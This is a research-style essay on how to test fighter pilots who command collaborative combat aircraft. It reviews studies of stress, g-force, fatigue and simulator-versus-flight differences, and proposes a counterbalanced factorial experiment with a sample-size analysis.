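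In Vietnam, Roman, Older and Jones recorded the heart rates of experienced Navy pilots flying A-4 attack jets. *In-Flight Physiological Monitoring of Student Pilots* (Melton and Wicks, 1967) reports that the rates peaked at launch from the carrier and at landing, and were lowest during the bombing runs. Aviation Week (1967) called the result unexpected. The missions were flown over South Vietnam, where air defences were lighter than in the North, so the bombing runs may have been less frightening than they sound. Many pilots also seem to get used to danger, or say they do. *Longitudinal Study of the Health Status of U.S. Navy Combat Pilots* cites a survey in which 80% of the Vietnam combat pilots sampled said they never dreaded a combat flight.

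Evidence on how threat affects thinking comes from laboratory experiments, where the threats are milder than in combat. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* reviews experiments on people working under threat of electric shock. The threat impaired working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. It also changed how much evidence people needed before they treated something as a threat. A CCA pilot who needs less evidence would approve more attacks on both real launchers and decoys.

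Stress doesn't always impair memory, however. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) had 21 young pilots answer aviation questions and do mental arithmetic in front of two stern examiners, while 21 others read and did easy sums. The stressed pilots' heart rates averaged 98 beats per minute, and the others' averaged 79. Both groups then watched a series of digits and judged whether each matched an earlier one. When they had to compare each digit with the one just before it, the stressed pilots were right 95% of the time and the others 92% (p = .03), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The groups didn't differ significantly on the easier and harder versions.

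Liang and colleagues had expected stress to make memory worse. The improvement they found instead is weak evidence, because it was not significant on a second measure of accuracy (p = .075). The pilots also took the memory test after the examiners had finished with them, when the stressed group's heart rate had fallen to 85, whereas a pilot under fire has to remember which CCA is doing what while the threat is still there.

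### G-force, fatigue and surprise

The best evidence on g-force concerns its most extreme effects. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, review a survey of 403 British military pilots, of whom 21.6% reported at least one episode of altered consciousness caused by g-force. They also describe centrifuge tests with 141 pilots, in which a measure of oxygen in the front of the brain fell by about 15% at the point of blackout. Neither study measured whether a fully conscious pilot in an ordinary hard turn takes longer to notice that a CCA has stopped jamming.

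Most of the experiments were too short to show the effects of fatigue. The Hornet pilots, for example, flew five-minute sessions. Dolan (2022) reports in *Study highlights the link between cognition, emotions, and physiology* that some executive functions, the mental skills people use to plan and control their actions, began to suffer after about seven hours of simulated fighter flight. Chan and colleagues write that fatigue on long flights can reduce vigilance even when executive functions seem intact. If so, a tired pilot might still give sensible orders but fail to notice when a CCA needs one.

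*Comparative analysis of machine-learning methods for prediction of pilot performance* describes the startle response as rapid and involuntary, and links it to worse performance among military pilots. Surprise is harder to stage in an experiment because volunteers usually guess that something will fail and may be waiting for it. Researchers can reduce this problem by running many missions in which nothing fails.

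### Jamming, lost links and casualties

*Models of Pilot Performance for Systems and Mission Evaluation* (Svensson, Angelborg-Thanderz and Wilson, 1999) reports a Swedish simulator study with 15 pilots. In the study's second phase, enemy aircraft jammed the pilot's radar on both types of mission, so there was no unjammed mission for comparison. The effect of jamming on attention therefore remains unknown, although researchers could measure it in a simulator by switching the jamming on and off.

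Lost links are just as easy to simulate, but direct measurements of how they affect a supervising pilot's attention seem to be missing too. The effect could be large, because if a CCA flying at 480 knots loses its link for 40 seconds, its symbol on the map may be more than five nautical miles from its actual position.

Casualties in combat can be heavy enough to affect whether simulator findings hold. Fey (2016), in *The Effects of Leadership on Carrier Air Wing Sixteen's Loss Rate*, studied an American air wing that lost half its aircraft and a third of its pilots in 122 days of combat in 1967 and 1968. Twenty aviators were killed or missing and seven were prisoners. The figures don't measure how these losses affected pilots' attention. Losses would also bring in replacement pilots, who may not be suited to a design that works for pilots with months of practice on it.

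### Why heart rate can't separate stress from workload

High workload and acute stress, the short-lived reaction to a threat, can both raise heart rate. A pilot with a heart rate of 100 might be calmly redirecting four CCAs or frightened with nothing to do. Taking tasks away would help the first pilot but not the second.

Allsop, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *Flying under pressure*, varied pressure and workload separately. Sixteen people with no flying experience practised 22 simulated instrument landings, then flew four more. During two of these they also did an easy listening task, and during the other two a hard one. One landing of each kind was under pressure, with a camera running, a public ranking and a €50 prize. Heart rate rose with the pressure but not with the harder listening task. The harder task, not the pressure, made people fly worse, so heart rate would not have shown an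 evaluator which landings were flown worse. People who became more anxious also tended to scan the instruments more randomly, but only while doing the harder task.

In other conditions, heart rate does track workload. Melton and Wicks describe research in a two-seat F-104 in which people's heart rates consistently rose when they switched from passenger to pilot. The danger was much the same in both roles, so the rise probably came from the work and responsibility of flying.

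Researchers can't simply subtract the effect of stress either. In *Emotional State and Cognitive Workload during a Flight Simulation*, eight private pilots flew with an easy or a hard second task, either alone or while evaluators watched and filmed them. Being watched lowered their heart rate, but only when the second task was easy (p = .049). With eight pilots, that could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that stress and workload each add a fixed amount to heart rate.

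Other body signals have similar problems. Chan and colleagues cite a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots whose reported effort rose during the mission. Brain activity, heart rate and sweating together explained only 2.2% of the variation in their ratings. Questionnaires are sometimes better at separating stress from workload. In *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors*, both excessive workload and negative feedback distressed people operating simulated drones, but only the feedback made them less engaged in the task. To tell stress from workload, researchers need to know what the pilot had to do at each moment and how the pilot felt about it, as well as the pilot's heart rate.

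### The same pilots in simulators and aircraft

In *Impact of Real and Simulated Flights on Psychophysiological Response of Military Pilots*, Fuentes-García, Clemente-Suárez and colleagues (2021) had 12 experienced Spanish pilots fly the same 45-minute mission in an F-5 fighter and in an F-5 simulator, in random order. The mission included air combat and an attack on a ground target.

| Average | Real F-5 | Simulator |
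|---|---|---|
| Heart rate during the mission | 93.8 | 70.8 |
| Heart rate afterwards | 98.1 | 74.6 |
| Physical exertion afterwards (6 to 20) | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Anxiety afterwards (20 to 80) | 28.2 | 24.8 |

The simulated mission barely raised the pilots' heart rate from its resting level of 69.8 beats per minute. The difference between the aircraft and the simulator during the mission was very large (effect size r = 0.85, where 0.5 counts as large), and the statistics imply that all or nearly all the pilots had a higher heart rate in the aircraft. The two flights did not differ significantly in their effect on anxiety, so G-force and vibration are more likely explanations than fear, though 12 pilots are too few to rule fear out. Measures of variation in the time between heartbeats, which many researchers use to track mental workload, did not differ significantly either.

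The gap between simulator and real flight is sometimes smaller. *A comparative study of psychophysiological reactions during simulator and real flight* measured people during selection tests, when they had a strong reason to try hard in both settings, and found similar heart and breathing rates in each. A simulator may raise the heart rate more when the result matters to the person in it.

In that study, blinking became less frequent in the simulator, as researchers expect when people concentrate on a display, but much more frequent in the aircraft, partly because people moved their eyes more. A cockpit system trained in a simulator to treat infrequent blinking as a sign of high workload could misjudge the pilot's workload in flight.

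Workload ratings seem to carry over from simulated to real flight better than body signals do. In *Assessment of the static upright balance index and brain blood oxygen levels*, 15 pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index in both settings, and those who gave high ratings in simulated flight tended to give high ratings in real flight. This correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of flight were equally hard.

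Svensson and colleagues compared 150 real missions by 20 fighter pilots with 40 simulated missions by 15 pilots. They calculated how strongly nine ratings, such as difficulty, workload and performance, were related in each setting. The two patterns were similar (r = .75). In both settings, workload was higher on harder missions, and awareness and performance were worse when workload was higher.

The exception was motivation, which rose with mission difficulty in the air but fell with it in the simulator. Pilots who find a simulated mission hopeless may stop trying, which they are unlikely to do in a real aircraft. Simulator results could therefore understate, as well as overstate, how well pilots handle hard missions.

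### Doing the task and serving the mission

Military testers use measures of performance to show how well someone did a task, for example how long an order took or whether it went to the right CCA. They use separate measures of effectiveness to show whether the task served the mission, for example whether the bombers reached their target without loss.

Better performance doesn't always make a mission more effective. Suppose a CCA has to start jamming a radar within 300 seconds, before friendly bombers come into its range, and needs 180 seconds to get into position. An order takes 12 seconds by touch and 6 by voice. The CCA is ready 108 seconds early with touch and 114 with voice, and the bombers are equally safe. The faster order would matter if the CCA needed 290 seconds to get into position, because it would then be 2 seconds late with touch and 4 seconds early with voice. If the radar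 is a decoy, the faster order only sends the CCA on a useless task sooner.

In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated strike mission in which participants flew a Rafale fighter and worked with a drone. Participants missed 33% of their strikes without help and 12.5% with a simple autopilot. Missions took about ten and a half minutes in both cases, so an evaluator who recorded only speed would have seen no benefit.

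Evaluators need both kinds of measure because mission results alone are coarse. In the Apache study, for instance, the expert observers rated every mission successful. If one cockpit design leads to success on 80% of missions and another on 90%, researchers would need about 200 independent missions with each design to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Counting targets hit, CCAs lost and wrong targets attacked gives more information per mission than recording success or failure. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2024), in *Loyal Wingman Assessment*, propose an experiment that would score how well the team defends a position separately from how smoothly a drone flies and how close it comes to the pilot.

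### A test that separates placement from delegation

No experiment so far has varied interface placement and delegation level independently for pilots who are also flying by hand. One could do so by testing all four combinations of two screen positions (on the pilot's thigh or in the main panel) and two delegation levels (orders to one CCA at a time or to the whole team). The screen, menus, text size, number of CCAs and missions would stay the same.

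Each pilot would fly three missions with each of the four combinations, or 12 in total, holding formation by hand for part of each one. In every set of three, the software would fail on one mission, a CCA would lose its link on another, and nothing would fail on the third. The order would vary so pilots couldn't predict it. The failures have to be possible at both delegation levels. A planner can't pick the wrong CCA when the pilot does the picking, so a fairer test would be a CCA that reports it is jamming when it isn't.

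The researchers would record, on a single clock:

- Ratings: the Bedford scale and the NASA Task Load Index, straight after each mission.
- Gaze: the longest look away from the lead aircraft, and the delay before the pilot first looks at the failed CCA.
- Flying accuracy: distance from the lead aircraft, height and speed.
- Mission results: targets hit, wrong targets attacked, and aircraft lost, including the pilot's own.

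The single clock would show whether a pilot dropped back before looking down or during a long look, which the Hornet study could not.

Suppose the average head-down time, in seconds per minute, came out like this:

| | Orders to one CCA | Orders to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Screen on the thigh | 24 | 12 |
| Screen in the main panel | 16 | 10 |

Moving the screen from the thigh to the panel saves 8 seconds when pilots order one CCA at a time, but only 2 seconds when they order the team. Team orders save 12 seconds with the screen on the thigh and 6 with it in the panel. An experiment that compared only individual orders on the thigh with team orders in the panel would find a saving of 14 seconds, but couldn't show how much came from each change. Testing all four combinations would show that an air force that had already bought good planning software would gain little from moving the screen.

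### Counterbalancing

People improve with practice and get worse as they tire, so the effect of the order of conditions can be mistaken for an effect of the design. Counterbalancing cancels out these effects by giving different pilots different orders. With four combinations called A, B, C and D, a quarter of the pilots could fly each of these orders: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each combination then appears equally often in each position and immediately after each of the others.

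In a study by Paul and colleagues, every participant flew first without help, then with the autopilot, then with an AI that offered to take over, and then repeated the sequence. Missed strikes fell from 33% without help to 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI. But each session with the AI came two sessions after the matching session without help, on an almost identical mission, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

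Counterbalancing fails when flying the conditions in one order has a different effect from flying them in reverse. A pilot who starts with team orders may learn to check the CCAs less and carry that habit into missions that need more checking. Training pilots thoroughly on all four combinations beforehand would reduce this effect. A separate comparison of the pilots' first combinations would also reduce it, but with far fewer pilots in each group.

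### Counting pilots instead of orders

Repeated orders from one pilot share that pilot's habits, so they are not independent cases, a problem that also affected the Munich planner study. Statisticians estimate how much information this costs with a simple formula:

Effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of orders is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of orders, m is the number per pilot, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between pilots. With eight pilots, 50 orders each and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 400 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 68. Increasing the orders to a thousand per pilot would raise it only to just below 80. Adding pilots helps more, because it samples more of the differences between them.

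Analysing one average saving per pilot avoids this problem, but a small group still leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose the pilots' average savings have a standard deviation of 4 seconds. With eight pilots, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 3.3 seconds either way, so researchers could easily miss a real saving of 2 seconds. With 24 pilots, the margin is about 1.7 seconds.

Small groups are worst at ruling out rare disasters, and many of these experiments have only eight or ten pilots because fighter pilots are scarce and expensive. If none of eight pilots flies into the ground while checking a CCA, the true rate could still be as high as 31% of pilots (at 95% confidence).

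### What simulators can and can't settle

Supporters argue that simulators are good enough for comparing designs. If combat slows every order by 3 seconds, the faster design is still faster by the same amount. Svensson and colleagues found similar patterns in the air and in the simulator, which supports this view. Simulators also let researchers repeat the same failure for every pilot, which would be impossible in a war and dangerous in flight. Trevithick quotes Cropsey, the Air Force general, as wanting to make "all of the trials and the errors in the virtual space" before risking lives.

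This argument works only if combat affects both designs equally. Suppose an order takes 8 seconds by touchscreen and 10 by switches on the stick. If a hard turn adds 6 seconds to the touchscreen order and 1 to the switches, the switches become faster, at 11 seconds against 14. Lost links could also change the ranking of delegation levels, since a CCA that has been given the goal can carry on without a link, while one waiting for its next instruction can't. Researchers can include lost links in a simulation, but they need a centrifuge or an aircraft to reproduce g-force.

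The case against using simulators to set absolute limits, such as four CCAs per pilot, is stronger. *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability*, a review, warns that a simulated task may be less mentally demanding than the real one because mistakes have no real consequences. Even a small increase in workload could matter a great deal, because in the Swedish simulator, pilots' ratings of their own awareness and performance were unrelated to workload when it was below average (r = −.02) but fell clearly as it rose above average (r = −.59). The study had only 35 cases across both halves of the workload range, so the exact turning point is uncertain. But a pilot who copes well with four CCAs in a simulator may be just below such a point, and the simulated mission would not reveal this.

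The simulator could also underestimate how many CCAs a pilot can manage, since pilots may try harder in the air and have better cues for flying the aircraft. An air force could check by repeating part of the test in a real jet with simulated CCAs, much as live-flight researchers have already done with simulated autonomy. If pilots who managed four CCAs in the simulator managed only three in the jet, the simulator's limit would be too high for flight, and the limit in combat might be lower still.
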